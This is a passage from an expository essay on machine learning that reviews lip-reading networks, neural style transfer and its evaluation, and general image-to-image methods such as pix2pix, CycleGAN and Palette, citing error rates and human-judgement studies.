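
| System trained on the YouTube clips | Word error rate (%) |
|---|---|
| LipNet's design, predicting phonemes | 89.8 |
| A variant of the design of Chung and colleagues | 76.8 |
| The new design, with a different recurrent layer and no normalisation | 72.7 |
| The new design, without the full language model | 53.6 |
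| The new design, complete | 40.9 |
| A speech recogniser given the sound | 18.3 |

The network in the third row had nearly as many weights as the complete system, the same kind of layers and the same loss, but it made nearly twice as many errors. It differed in details such as normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside the network to keep training stable. "The same recipe" therefore means only that general methods carried over from one task to the next, and the engineers still had to find the settings that made them work.

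### Comparisons with professional lip readers

Chung and colleagues hired a professional lip reader with about ten years' experience to transcribe 200 of their test clips. The lip reader could see the whole face, knew which programme each clip came from, and could replay each clip for up to ten times its length. The lip reader's error rate was 73.8% on the clips they attempted, or 87.6% if the clips they declined count as failures. The network had a lower error rate of 50.2%.

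On the YouTube clips, professional lipreaders got 92.9% of words wrong without context. Shillingford and colleagues then gave them the video's title, its category and the first six words of the clip, and asked for the rest. The error rate fell to 86.4%, more than double the system's 40.9%.

These tests show that the networks transcribe short clips of strangers better than professionals do. They don't show who would do better in a conversation, where a lip reader knows the topic, gets used to the speaker and can ask for a repeat. The networks had also trained on thousands of similar clips. One sentence the BBC network got entirely right was "according to the latest figures from the Office for National Statistics", a phrase that a news programme repeats often. Filters also helped the YouTube system. Only about 2% of candidate clips passed them, and Shillingford and colleagues wrote that the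 system performs poorly when the speaker is too far away or turned too far from the camera.

### Learning from sound and video together

Transcripts are expensive, but most videos of people talking come with sound. Shi, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Audio-Visual Speech Representation by Masked Multimodal Cluster Prediction*, used that sound as a source of free training answers, a form of self-supervision. Their system, AV-HuBERT, learns in stages:

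1. A program measures the sound at each moment and sorts the moments into groups that sound similar. The group numbers serve as rough, automatically produced labels for speech sounds.
2. The training program hides stretches of the sound and replaces stretches of the lip video with other footage of the same speaker. The network has to predict the group numbers for the altered stretches.
3. Sometimes the program removes the sound or the video altogether. Otherwise the network could ignore the lips, because the sound is so much easier to use.
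4. The program sorts the moments again, this time using the network's own internal numbers, and training repeats with the improved labels.

Finally, the researchers remove the sound and fine-tune the network on lip video with transcripts.

AV-HuBERT had an error rate of 32.5% after pretraining on 1,759 hours of video without transcripts and training on only 30 hours of transcribed video. The same network trained from scratch on the 30 hours had an error rate of 92.3%. With 433 hours of transcribed video, pretraining cut the error rate from 62.3% to 28.6%.

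Pretraining helped even without extra video. When Shi and colleagues pretrained the network on the same 433 hours that they later used for fine-tuning, the error fell from 62.3% to 41.6%. Using sound also helped. In a smaller experiment, the full method had an error of 58.2%, against 80.1% for a version that started from groups based on image features and never used sound. Learning to predict sounds made the network much better at reading silent lips, which is a strong form of transfer.

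### The path of error rates on LRS3

Most of these results were measured on LRS3, a dataset that Afouras, Chung and Zisserman built from more than 400 hours of TED and TEDx talks (*LRS3-TED*, 2018). It gave companies and universities a common test, though its test set is only about an hour long. The selected results below use video alone. Makino and colleagues worked at Google. Auto-AVSR, by Ma and colleagues, added thousands of hours of video that speech recognisers had transcribed.

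| System | Year | Training video | Word error rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shillingford and colleagues | 2018 | 3,886 hours, none from LRS3 | 55.1 |
| Makino and colleagues | 2019 | 31,000 hours | 33.6 |
| AV-HuBERT, with added machine-made transcripts | 2022 | 1,759 hours, of which 433 had human transcripts | 26.9 |
| Auto-AVSR | 2023 | 3,448 hours | 19.1 |
| Google's Conformer system | 2023 | about 100,000 hours | 12.8 |

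The last row comes from *Conformers are All You Need for Visual Speech Recognition* by Chang, Liao and colleagues (2023), and 12.8% still appears to be the lowest published figure. *Adapting Speech Foundation Models for Unified Multimodal Speech Recognition* (2025) reached 20.9% with 1,759 hours and acknowledged that it trailed Google's system. With sound, the best system in *AVSRBench* gets less than 1% of the words on LRS3 wrong.

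Chang and colleagues also made their system less specific to lips. Earlier researchers had put much effort into the first stage, which processes the pixels around the mouth. Chang and colleagues replaced it with a single linear step that computes weighted sums of the pixels. They moved the model's capacity into a larger Conformer, a speech-recognition architecture that adds convolutions to a transformer. Later colourisation systems similarly dropped much of the design specific to colour.

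The improvement in the table reflects both better methods and more data, but other results help to separate the two. *GLip* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists systems that used only LRS3's own video. Their error fell from 46.9% for a 2021 system to 30.1% for GLip, mostly because of better methods. Increasing Auto-AVSR's training video from 818 to 3,448 hours cut its error from 33.0% to 19.1%, so data mattered about as much.

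LRS3 scores also overstate how well these systems perform. On WildVSR, a newer test built by the same procedure from more varied YouTube videos, Auto-AVSR's error rate is 38.6%, double its LRS3 figure, and AV-HuBERT's is 51.7%. The systems also make more errors when the mouth is covered. On LRS3 clips where a hand or a microphone hid part of the lower face, the system of Wang, Yang and colleagues had an error rate of 35.1%, and a version of Auto-AVSR had one of 41.0%.

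### Do language models help, or only more data?

A lip-reading network has an encoder, which turns video into lists of numbers, and a decoder, which turns those numbers into text. From about 2024, several groups replaced the decoder with a large language model, hoping its knowledge of English would resolve ambiguities in the lip movements. The error rates they reported were lower, but usually only slightly. *SLAM-LLM* (2026), for example, reached an error rate of 28.3% on LRS3, against 28.6% for AV-HuBERT with its ordinary decoder and the same data.

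Jain and Harte (2025), in *From Hype to Insight*, tested whether the new decoders caused the gains. They started every system from the same pretrained AV-HuBERT encoder and varied the decoder and the training data. LRS2 is a collection of BBC clips similar to the one Chung and colleagues used, and adding it to LRS3 increased the training data from 433 to 657 hours. Decoder sizes are in billions of weights.

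| Training data | Decoder | Error on LRS3 (%) | Error on WildVSR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRS3 | Ordinary | 28.7 | 51.7 |
| LRS3 | Language model, 8 billion | 27.8 | 53.8 |
| LRS3 | Language model, 13 billion | 25.7 | 49.8 |
| LRS2 and LRS3 | Ordinary | 28.3 | 47.9 |
| LRS2 and LRS3 | Language model, 1 billion | 26.1 | 48.5 |
| LRS2 and LRS3 | Language model, 13 billion | 24.7 | 47.0 |

With the ordinary decoder, the extra data changed the error on LRS3 by only 0.4 points but cut it by 3.8 points on WildVSR. With the combined data, switching to the largest language model cut the error by 3.6 points on LRS3 but only 0.9 on WildVSR. So the language model helped mainly on talks like those in the training set, while more varied video helped more on unfamiliar footage. The first row is the original published AV-HuBERT model, which had a different training schedule from the rest, so small differences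 from it mean little.

Other comparisons in the study support the same conclusion. Four language models of about 13 billion weights, from different developers, scored within 1.5 points of each other. When Jain and Harte left the encoder's weights unchanged during fine-tuning, a 7-billion-weight decoder scored 28.5% on LRS3 and the ordinary one 28.7%. Measures of whether the transcript kept its meaning also barely differed. Jain and Harte concluded that the encoder is now the bottleneck and that the language models add knowledge of wording but don't improve the reading of the lips.

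A later result suggests that how researchers train the language model matters more than its size. In *Phoneme-Level Visual Speech Recognition via Point-Visual Fusion and Language Model Reconstruction*, Teng, Zhang and Saitoh (2025) used one network to predict phonemes from video and a translation model to turn the phonemes into English. The error on LRS3 was 30.6% when the translation model trained only on correct phonemes. It fell to 17.3% when a fifth of the training phonemes were wrong, because the model learned to recover from mistakes like those the video network makes.

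Teng and colleagues present this as a result from only 438 hours of video, but they started part of their network from the weights of Auto-AVSR, which was trained on other collections as well. The group's follow-up, *Curriculum-Based Noise Adaptation for Phoneme-to-Text Reconstruction in Visual Speech Recognition* (Teng, Zhang and Saitoh, 2026), trained the translation model on more realistic errors. With another of the group's video networks, this lowered the error on LRS3 slightly, from 30.3% to 29.7%.

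### Single words and the role of guessing

If lip-reading systems depend heavily on context, they should perform poorly without it. In *The Lipreading Gap*, Jain and Harte (2026) tested this by running four existing systems, without further training, on silent clips of 2,189 single words. In earlier experiments, 410 people had watched clips like these and guessed the words, with at least ten people per word.

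People had a word error rate of 0.83, meaning they got about 17% of the words right. The larger version of Auto-AVSR did best, at 0.65. AV-HuBERT scored 0.96, a smaller Auto-AVSR 1.11, and VSP-LLM, which has a language-model decoder, 1.98. Scores above 1 are possible because the systems often output several words when only one was spoken. For "gondola", VSP-LLM output "you are not alone", and none of the ten people shown that clip got it right either.

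Only one of the four systems beat people on whole words, though three beat them on phonemes and visemes. The best system also differed from people in which words it got right. Its successes correlated with theirs at 0.37, whereas the successes of two groups of people correlated at 0.74.

Jain and Harte then tested how well the systems' errors are predicted by a word's visual difficulty and by its frequency in LRS3's training transcripts. They measured visual difficulty by how far people's guesses were from the right word. Averaged over the four systems, the correlation with error had a magnitude of 0.35 for word frequency and 0.22 for visual difficulty. They concluded that the systems rely mainly on learned language patterns rather than visual perception.

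These results have other possible explanations. Words that are common in the transcripts are also common in the training video, so the network's advantage on them could come partly from having more visual examples to learn from. Visual difficulty was measured from human guesses, and a network that detects movements people miss would find different words difficult even if it used only the video. Visibility still clearly affected the best system, whose error rate was 0.48 on words that people found visually clear and 0.79 on the rest.

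Jain and Harte base their other main argument on a program that used no video. It received the first few phonemes of each word and picked a likely word from LRS3's vocabulary. With two phonemes it got 11% of the words right, fewer than people did. With three it got 41%, more than people (17%) or the best lip-reading system (35%).

This comparison is weaker than it looks because the program received the correct phonemes. A lip reader who watches someone say "bat" can't tell whether the first sound is "b", "p" or "m", but the program was told. For a word as short as "bat", three phonemes make up the whole word. The experiment shows that a few correct sounds greatly narrow down an English word, which is why a language model is so useful to a lip reader. To show that the systems hardly need the lips, the experiment would have to give the program either visemes or phonemes with as many mistakes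 as a real lip-reading network makes.

LipNet, AV-HuBERT, Auto-AVSR and VSP-LLM are specialist models, and their results are evidence that the same recipe works across tasks and that learning transfers between them. VSP-LLM contains a general language model, but it processes video with AV-HuBERT's encoder and a layer trained on lip-reading data. Jain and Harte did not test general multimodal models such as Gemini, GPT or Claude in either study, so their results do not show whether a model that accepts video and instructions could read lips from a prompt alone.

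## Case study: painting a photograph in an artist's style

Colourisers and lip readers train on examples with known answers, which style transfer lacks. In *A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style*, Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015) avoided this problem by not training a network themselves. They took one that others had trained to name the objects in photographs, and used its internal numbers to define both what a picture shows and how it is painted. Later experiments suggest that the recognition training mattered less than it seemed, so the method may be a less impressive case of transfer from recognising objects to making art.

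### From random speckle to a painting

The network, VGG-19, is a slightly deeper version of the VGG-16 that Larsson and colleagues used for colourisation. Each layer has many channels. A channel is the output of one small grid of weights applied at every position in the picture, and its numbers are called activations. Fᵢₖ is the activation of channel i at position k.

To find out how much of a photograph each layer retains, Gatys and colleagues started with an image of random speckle and changed its pixels until its activations at that layer matched the photograph's. Matching an early layer gave an almost perfect copy. Matching a late layer gave the same objects in the same places, but with different fine detail. They therefore defined content as the activations at one fairly late layer, the tenth of 16 convolutional layers. If P holds the photograph's activations at that layer, the content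 loss is

L_content = ½ Σ (Fᵢₖ − Pᵢₖ)²

summed over all channels and positions.

Style needed a description that leaves out where things are. They used the Gram matrix, a table with one entry for each pair of channels:

Gᵢⱼ = Σₖ Fᵢₖ Fⱼₖ

Each entry in a Gram matrix is the sum, over all positions, of the product of two channels' activations, so it is large when both channels are active in the same places. The style loss is the squared difference between the new image's Gram matrices and the painting's, scaled for size and averaged over five layers.

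The program then works as follows:

1. It runs the photograph through the network and stores the activations at the content layer.
2. It runs the painting through the network and stores the Gram matrices at the five style layers.
3. It runs an image of random speckle through the network and computes α × (content loss) + β × (style loss).
4. It uses gradient descent to change the image's pixels so that this total falls, and repeats steps 3 and 4 until the picture looks finished.

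In ordinary training, the pictures stay fixed and the weights change. Here the weights stay fixed and the picture changes.

Gatys and colleagues repainted a photograph of a riverfront in Tübingen in the styles of Turner, Van Gogh, Munch, Picasso and Kandinsky. Usually no image matches both the content and the style perfectly, so the user has to choose their weights, α and β. Too much weight on style produces a texture made from the painting, with hardly any trace of the photograph.

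### What a Gram matrix records

Suppose a layer has two channels and the picture has four positions. Channel 1 responds to blue and has activations (1, 0, 1, 0). Channel 2 responds to curved strokes and has activations (1, 0, 0, 1). Then

G₁₁ = 1 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 2
G₂₂ = 1 + 0 + 0 + 1 = 2
G₁₂ = G₂₁ = 1×1 + 0×0 + 1×0 + 0×1 = 1

and the Gram matrix is [[2, 1], [1, 2]]. Blue appears in two places, curved strokes appear in two places, and they coincide in one.

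Reordering the four positions as 3, 1, 4, 2 changes the channels to (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), but the matrix is still [[2, 1], [1, 2]]. Any shuffle that moves both channels together leaves it unchanged, because a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. With channel 1 in its original order, shuffling only channel 2 to (0, 1, 0, 1) would turn the 1s into 0s, because blue and curved strokes would no longer coincide. The matrix therefore records which features occur together but not where they occur, so it describes texture rather than layout.

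Some small-scale arrangement does survive. Each activation depends on a patch of the picture, so a brushstroke that fits inside a patch can keep its form, but the position of the moon in *The Starry Night* is lost. The patches are larger in later layers, and when Gatys and colleagues added these layers to the style loss, the program copied larger structures from the painting and the results looked smoother.

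### Faster methods

The original method is slow because every step needs a forward and a backward pass through VGG. Johnson, Alahi and Li (2016), in *Perceptual Losses for Real-Time Style Transfer and Super-Resolution*, trained a second network to produce the finished picture in a single pass. For each of 80,000 training photographs, the new network produced a picture, VGG supplied the content and style losses, and gradient descent adjusted the new network's weights.

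Training the fast network took about four hours per painting. The trained network then processed a 512-by-512-pixel picture in 0.05 seconds, while 500 steps of the original method took 55 seconds. The network's loss was about as low as the original method's after 50 to 100 steps, and the pictures looked similar.

Each of these networks could imitate only one painting. Huang and Belongie (2017), in *Arbitrary Style Transfer in Real-time with Adaptive Instance Normalization*, removed that limit with a simple formula. Let x be one channel's activations for the photograph and y the same channel's activations for the painting:

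AdaIN(x, y) = σ(y) × (x − μ(x)) / σ(x) + μ(y)

Here μ is the mean over all positions and σ is the standard deviation. Suppose a channel that responds to brushstrokes has mean 2 and standard deviation 1 in the photograph, and mean 10 and standard deviation 3 in the painting. An activation of 3 in the photograph becomes 3 × (3 − 2)/1 + 10 = 13. The channel is now as active on average as it was for the painting, but it is still most active in the same places as in the photograph. A second network, trained on roughly 80,000 photographs and as many paintings, turns the adjusted activations back into a picture.

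This took about 0.1 seconds at the same size, including the time to process the painting, and it worked on paintings not in the training data. Some results were slightly worse than those of the slower or single-style methods. Huang and Belongie thought a trade-off between speed, flexibility and quality was unavoidable.

Johnson and colleagues' system follows the same recipe, with separate weights for each painting. Huang and Belongie's network takes the style as an input and keeps its weights fixed, which resembles prompting, but it can do only this one task.

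### Did recognition training make it work?

Gatys and colleagues suggested that their method may work because a network trained to recognise objects learns to separate what an object is from how it looks. The network has to give the same answer when lighting, colour or surface changes, so the ability to transfer style would be a by-product of learning to recognise objects.

In *Demystifying Neural Style Transfer*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2017) treated the list of activations at each position in a picture as one sample. They proved that the style loss at each layer, which compares Gram matrices, equals, up to a constant, the squared maximum mean discrepancy between the two pictures' samples, with the kernel k(x, y) = (xᵀy)². Maximum mean discrepancy is a standard statistical measure of the distance between two distributions, so style transfer amounts to matching the distribution of features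 in the painting while ignoring their positions.

Matching Gram matrices only partially matches the distributions of activations. For example, a channel with activations (1, 1, 1, 1) and another with (2, 0, 0, 0) both have a Gram matrix of 4. Li and colleagues also got good pictures by matching only each channel's mean and standard deviation, the two numbers that Huang and Belongie's formula transfers.

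A more direct test is to use an untrained network. Gatys and colleagues had tried this for textures and got only noise, but in 2016 two groups found that the lack of training had not caused the failure. Ustyuzhaninov, Brendel and colleagues, whose team included Gatys and Bethge, used a single layer with 1,024 channels in *Texture Synthesis Using Shallow Convolutional Networks with Random Filters* (2016). The layer's grids of random weights ranged from 3 to 55 pixels across. The textures were often about as good as those from the trained VGG and sometimes better, especially for regular patterns such as brick walls. The team suggested that the earlier attempt had failed because the optimiser stopped too soon. Their textures varied less from one sample to the next, so part of their quality may have come from staying close to the original.

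In *A Powerful Generative Model Using Random Weights for the Deep Image Representation*, He, Wang and Hopcroft (2016) performed style transfer using VGG's architecture with random weights in place of the trained ones. They judged the pictures comparable to those from the trained network, though the trained network's had slightly smoother lines. For each layer, they drew several sets of random weights and kept the set that best reconstructed a reference image of a monkey, so the weights were not purely random. This selection is a weak form of training, far less than training the network to recognize a thousand kinds of object.

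### Why better recognisers painted worse

ResNet is better than VGG at recognition but produces much worse style transfers, which suggests that recognition training is not the main ingredient. Wang, Li and Vasconcelos (2021), in *Rethinking and Improving the Robustness of Image Style Transfer*, traced most of the problem to residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output and make deep networks easier to train for recognition. Removing these connections from ResNet greatly improved its pictures, and adding them to a network resembling VGG made its pictures much worse.

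Residual connections let a few activations grow from layer to layer until they dominate the Gram matrix. Suppose one entry should be 100 and another 1. A 10% error in the large entry adds 10² = 100 to the squared error, while getting 0 for the small one adds only 1. Gradient descent therefore reproduces a few strong patterns from the painting and neglects the rest.

Wang and colleagues fixed this without retraining the network. Before computing the loss, they passed the activations through a softmax function, which here reduces the peaks and raises the small values. They then asked people on Mechanical Turk which of two pictures looked more like the painting. Thirty people judged each pair.

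| First network | Second network | Preferred first (%) | Preferred second (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained ResNet | Trained ResNet, smoothed | 17.0 | 83.0 |
| Untrained ResNet | Untrained ResNet, smoothed | 15.7 | 84.3 |
| Trained VGG | Trained ResNet, smoothed | 33.3 | 66.7 |
| Untrained VGG | Untrained ResNet, smoothed | 23.3 | 76.7 |

Wang and colleagues concluded that architecture matters more than learned weights for style transfer. The votes support half of this conclusion, since they show that a small change to the loss has a large effect with or without training. But no vote compared a trained network with an untrained one, so the claim that training adds little rests on example pictures. The judges were also asked only about style, and training may help more with content.

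In Johnson and colleagues' pictures, people and animals stayed recognisable while backgrounds warped. The researchers suggested that VGG's training on photographs of people and animals was the reason. On this evidence, an untrained network can capture texture quite well, but recognition training probably affects which parts of the photograph stay recognisable.

### Do recognition networks rely on texture?

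In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues used Gatys's method to make pictures that combined one object's shape with another's texture, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. They showed these to people and to convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%.

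The preference for texture came largely from the training data. Geirhos and colleagues used Huang and Belongie's method to repaint ImageNet in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer identified the object. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures chose the shape 81% of the time.

A bias towards texture would help explain why a recognition network is so useful for copying brushwork. But it fits poorly with the explanation of Gatys and colleagues, because a network that labels a cat as an elephant when the cat is shown with an elephant's skin hasn't learned to ignore appearance.

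Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the finding in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They point out that the "texture" in the mixed pictures covered the background as well as the object and still contained pieces of shape. People also answered by clicking icons that showed outlines, which may have nudged them towards shape.

Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time. When they smoothed away texture, a standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy. When they cut each picture into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, it kept 28%, compared with 62% for a ResNet-50 trained with newer methods and 76% for people. They concluded that these networks depend on local shape, meaning the form of small parts, and that modern training reduces this dependence.

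By their own measures, their smoothing removed only about half of the texture, so the 80% figure overstates how well the network does without texture. The disagreement between the two studies is also partly about terminology. The edge of an eye or the curl of a brushstroke can count as texture or as local shape, and Gram matrices record both.

### Diffusion models and prompted editors

Researchers kept improving these methods, and CycleGAN learned to turn photographs into paintings from a collection of each, without matched pairs. Diffusion models changed the task more. They had already learned to generate pictures in many styles, so researchers could transfer a style by guiding such a model with the photograph and either a painting or a description of the style.

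One way to apply an artist's style is to fine-tune a small set of extra weights, called a LoRA, for each style. Lokesh, Singh and colleagues (2026) made the test pictures for *StyleJudge* this way, using one image generator and twelve interchangeable LoRAs. This is close to Johnson's method of training one network per painting, except that the styles share nearly all their weights. Other methods take the style from a single reference picture. *Salvation Lies Within* (2026) aims to draw out the style-transfer ability that the general image model FLUX.2-Klein already has.

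Preserving content still conflicts with applying style. In the *StyleID++* (2026) comparisons, several diffusion methods applied the style strongly but changed a squirrel's pose or a person's face, while others kept the structure but applied the style incompletely. Diffusion has also made it common for objects from the painting to leak into the result.

General image editors such as ChatGPT and Google's Nano Banana need no separate style-transfer program. The user uploads a photograph and asks for a watercolour. *Can Nano Banana 2 Replace Traditional Image Restoration Models?* (2026) explains that these editors treat any change to a picture as generating a new one, guided by words and images. Video generators can also restyle pictures, as Wiedemer and colleagues found with Veo 3.

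Specialist systems still have advantages when the user supplies an unusual reference picture. In the examples in *Mixture of Style Experts for Diverse Image Stylization* (2026), Nano Banana often returned the photograph almost unchanged, and ChatGPT did better but applied the style too weakly. *TeleStyle V2* (2026) compares a specialist system with the newer Nano Banana Pro. The specialist's developers found that it won by a surprisingly wide margin, but they suspected that their test set was biased and withheld the figures. They claimed only that the two were almost on par at restyling a photograph while preserving its content.

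Both comparisons come from people who built one of the methods being compared. They also test how well a method matches a particular picture, which is harder to do from general knowledge of styles than meeting a request for "watercolour".

### Judging pictures that have no right answer

Most papers compare methods by asking people to choose among results, and the developers' own method usually wins. In *CoCoDiff* (2026), 25 people chose the new method 49% of the time, averaged over style and content, against 17% for the diffusion method StyleID and under 3% for Huang and Belongie's method. In *Style-CCL* (2026), 20 people chose the new method 73% of the time overall and StyleID 4%. On content alone, the new method led the runner-up by only 30% to 28%. The studies used different pictures and compared different methods, so their percentages can't be combined into a ranking.

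Automatic scores are a poor test of a method trained on the same quantity. A program that minimises the difference between Gram matrices will do well on a score based on Gram matrices, whatever people think of its pictures. Scores can also miss qualities that people value. In *Leveraging Diffusion Models for Stylization using Multiple Style Images* (2025), an older, non-diffusion method did better with 23 human judges than its scores suggested, because it preserved the fine detail of the style.

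Lokesh and colleagues measured the problem using 728 human ratings across ten styles. CLIP is a network trained to match pictures with captions, and LPIPS uses a network's activations to measure how alike two pictures look. Their own model, StyleJudge, is a small model trained on the scores of a much larger one.

| Automatic score | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Gram-matrix loss | 0.04 |
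| CLIP similarity | 0.17 |
| LPIPS, higher when closer to the photograph | −0.40 |
| StyleJudge | 0.29 |
| The larger model that taught StyleJudge | 0.33 |

The LPIPS result is negative because successful restyling moves a picture away from the original photograph. Reversing the score would give a correlation of 0.40, higher than StyleJudge's, but the reversed score would also reward ruining the picture. The low figure for the Gram-matrix loss is weak evidence about Gatys's method, because Lokesh and colleagues describe the older scores as working without any example of the intended style, whereas Gatys's loss compares the result with the painting. The ratings came from three members of the project team, and each picture was rated by only one of them.

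Deng, Ioannou and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptually Aligned Evaluation of Style Transfer*, ran a much larger study. They estimate that researchers have published 500 to 1,000 methods. They chose 12, from Gatys's original to ChatGPT, and applied each to every combination of 12 artworks and 6 photographs, which gave 864 pictures. After quality checks, they had 34,608 votes from 264 people, who judged style, content and the overall combination separately.

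People agreed only moderately. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement on style was 0.55 when both pictures came from the same photograph and artwork. If each picture wins half the time, this means two people gave the same answer about 77% of the time. When the pictures came from different pairs, it fell to 0.39. Agreement on content was higher in both cases. Deng and colleagues also trained a scoring model on the votes. It matched human rankings much better than earlier scores, but they designed it for their own set of artworks and photographs.

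Another recent benchmark, in *OmniStyle2* (2025), has 81 styles, from pixel art to origami, and 60 content images. It scores content, style and leakage from the reference picture separately, which is more informative than a single total because a method can raise its style score by damaging the content.

### The Studio Ghibli images of spring 2025

In late March 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT a new image generator, part of its GPT-4o model, and users began turning their photographs into scenes in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. According to Reuters' *Ghibli effect* (2025), the craze strained OpenAI's servers, and market data showed ChatGPT's average weekly users passing 150 million for the first time that year. Fortune (2025) reported a million new users in one hour. OpenAI's chief operating officer reported that more than 130 million people made over 700 million images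 in about the first week (The Decoder, *ChatGPT's image generation explodes with 700M creations in first week*).

The same model also produced LEGO scenes, Muppets and pixel art, as Xataka On's *One Million New Users in One Hour* describes, although Fortune called the feature a "filter", the usual word for an app that applies one fixed look. Users could get each style by typing a new sentence into ChatGPT, whereas Johnson's method would have needed a new network for each. They could then ask ChatGPT for help with an email.

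These figures are good evidence that a general model can take over a task that once had its own apps. They don't measure how many people stopped using those apps, and many users may never have tried a style filter before. The 700 million images also include every kind of picture, not just restyled photographs.

The wave is weaker evidence that the model could perform a task it had not learned. Studio Ghibli's films are famous, and pictures in their style are common online, so the model had probably trained on many of them. Gatys's program needed only one painting, which could be by an unknown artist. With ChatGPT, naming a style works only if the model has already learned it, which is also why the feature led to a copyright dispute. OpenAI made ChatGPT refuse requests to imitate living artists, but Fortune (2025) reported in April that users could still imitate a studio's style, even though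 Ghibli's co-founder Hayao Miyazaki was still working.

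## Experiments that apply one method or one network to many tasks

The colourisers, lip readers and style-transfer programs came from different groups, and each group adapted its method to its task. Between 2016 and 2021, several groups tested directly whether one method suits many tasks by keeping the method fixed and changing only the training data. Others tried the harder test of training one network on many tasks together.

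### One loss for many kinds of picture

Isola, Zhu and colleagues (2016), in *Image-to-Image Translation with Conditional Adversarial Networks*, pointed out that many problems in graphics and vision involve turning one picture of a scene into another. Their system, pix2pix, used the same architecture and loss for all of these problems, with separate weights for each. It turned black-and-white photographs into colour, maps into aerial photographs, outlines into shoes and handbags, day into night, and thermal images into ordinary ones. It also filled in missing parts of photographs and converted between street scenes and label maps, in which each colour stands for a class such as road or car.

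The system has two networks. The generator G turns the input x into an output. The second network, D, receives the input together with either the real output y or the generator's version, and estimates the probability that the pair is real. Leaving out some random noise in the generator, the loss is

L = E[log D(x, y)] + E[log(1 − D(x, G(x)))] + λ E[|y − G(x)|]

where E is an average over training examples and λ is 100. Training adjusts D to raise the first two terms and G to lower the total.

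The last term, the absolute error, keeps the output close to the right answer but can't deal with uncertainty. In the colourisation example, some objects are red (a = +60) half the time and green (a = −60) the other half. For these objects, any prediction between −60 and +60 has an average absolute error of 60, so this term doesn't favour red or green over grey. The adversarial terms do, because D can learn that these objects are never grey.

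Isola and colleagues tested the parts of the loss on street scenes, generating photographs from label maps and label maps from photographs. To score the generated photographs, they ran an existing recognition network on them and measured the percentage of pixels it labelled correctly. Real photographs scored 80%.

| Loss | Photographs from label maps (% of pixels) | Label maps from photographs (% of pixels) |
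|---|---|---|
| Absolute error only | 42 | 86 |
| Adversarial only | 57 | 74 |
| Both | 66 | 83 |

The combined loss worked both for making photographs from label maps and for making label maps from photographs, but it was the best choice only for photographs. Plain absolute error was best for label maps. A label map can match many photographs, but a photograph has roughly one correct label map, so the adversarial terms have less uncertainty to resolve when the output is a label map.

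The architecture was also designed on the assumption that a task's input and output have the same edges. Extra connections carried fine detail from the early layers straight to the late ones, which helps when this is true. When Isola and colleagues removed these connections, the score for generated photographs fell from 55% to 29%.

On colourisation, pix2pix did worse than a system designed for the task. It fooled human judges on 22.5% of trials, compared with 27.8% for the 2016 system of Zhang and colleagues. A squared-error version of that system fooled them on 16.3%, which was not a statistically significant difference from pix2pix. Greyish pictures were a common failure of pix2pix, even though its adversarial terms should have discouraged them.

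Training the method on 400 pictures of building façades took less than two hours on one graphics processor. After Isola and colleagues released their code, people used it to turn sketches into Pokémon and outlines into cats. Some of them may have modified the code, so these projects are better evidence that the method was easy to adapt than that it worked unchanged on new tasks.

### Learning from unmatched collections

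pix2pix needs matched pairs, and nobody has a photograph of the exact scene in front of Monet's easel. Zhu, Park and colleagues (2017), in *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks*, removed this requirement. Their system, CycleGAN, learns from two separate collections, such as landscape photographs and Monet's paintings.

One network, G, turns photographs into paintings, and another, F, turns paintings into photographs. Each has an adversarial network that compares its output with the real collection. This isn't enough on its own, because G could turn a photograph of a harbour into a convincing Monet of a haystack. Zhu and colleagues therefore added a loss for the round trip:

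L_cyc = E[|F(G(x)) − x|] + E[|G(F(y)) − y|]

Here x is a photograph and y is a painting. If a harbour in the photograph becomes a haystack in the painting, F is unlikely to recover the harbour, so the loss is large.

CycleGAN learned Monet's style from 1,073 paintings and Van Gogh's from 400, whereas the method of Gatys and colleagues copied the style of a single painting. CycleGAN used the same method to turn horses into zebras and summer scenes into winter ones.

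Giving up matched pairs reduced accuracy. In labeling street photographs, CycleGAN, which trains without matched pairs, got 58% of pixels right, while pix2pix, which trains with them, got 85%. Even 58% overstates CycleGAN's performance, since a version without the round-trip loss scored 53% while producing the same label map for every photograph. This was presumably possible because street scenes have such similar layouts. On a stricter score, which averages the overlap between predicted and real regions over all classes, that version got 0.07 and the full system got 0.16.

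CycleGAN could change colour and texture but had little success with shape. When trained to turn dogs into cats, it barely changed the picture. Zhu and colleagues thought the generator might be responsible, because its design, taken from Johnson and colleagues' fast style-transfer network, suited changes in appearance.

### One diffusion recipe for four tasks

Saharia, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *Palette*, replaced the adversarial loss with diffusion and used the result for four tasks: colourisation, filling in a hole (inpainting), extending a picture beyond its edges (uncropping) and repairing damage from heavy JPEG compression. The network f has to predict the random noise ε mixed into the correct picture y:

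loss = ‖ f(x, √γ·y + √(1−γ)·ε, γ) − ε ‖²

The value γ sets how much of the picture remains, from all of it at 1 to none at 0. The input x is the grey photograph for colourisation and the damaged one for JPEG repair. The architecture and settings were the same for all four tasks, except that the inpainting loss covered only the pixels in the hole, which sped up training. The system used red, green and blue values even for colourisation, where most earlier systems had used a format that separates colour from brightness.

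This time the general method, Palette, beat the specialist systems. Its colourised images fooled human judges 47.8% of the time, close to the ideal 50%, compared with 36.6% for ColTran, a transformer built for colourisation. In uncropping, Palette's images fooled judges 40% of the time, compared with 25% and 15% for two specialist systems.

Diffusion accounts for only part of this success. Saharia and colleagues also trained the same architecture with plain squared error, and its colours fooled judges 39.5% of the time, slightly more often than ColTran's. A squared-error network fooled judges only 21% of the time in a 2016 test by Zhang and colleagues. The two tests used different judges, but a gap this large suggests that newer architectures and longer training brought much of the improvement that had once seemed to require a special loss.

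### Putting every answer in one format

pix2pix, CycleGAN and Palette all produce pictures. A network that also writes sentences or controls a robot needs some way to produce different kinds of output from the same weights.

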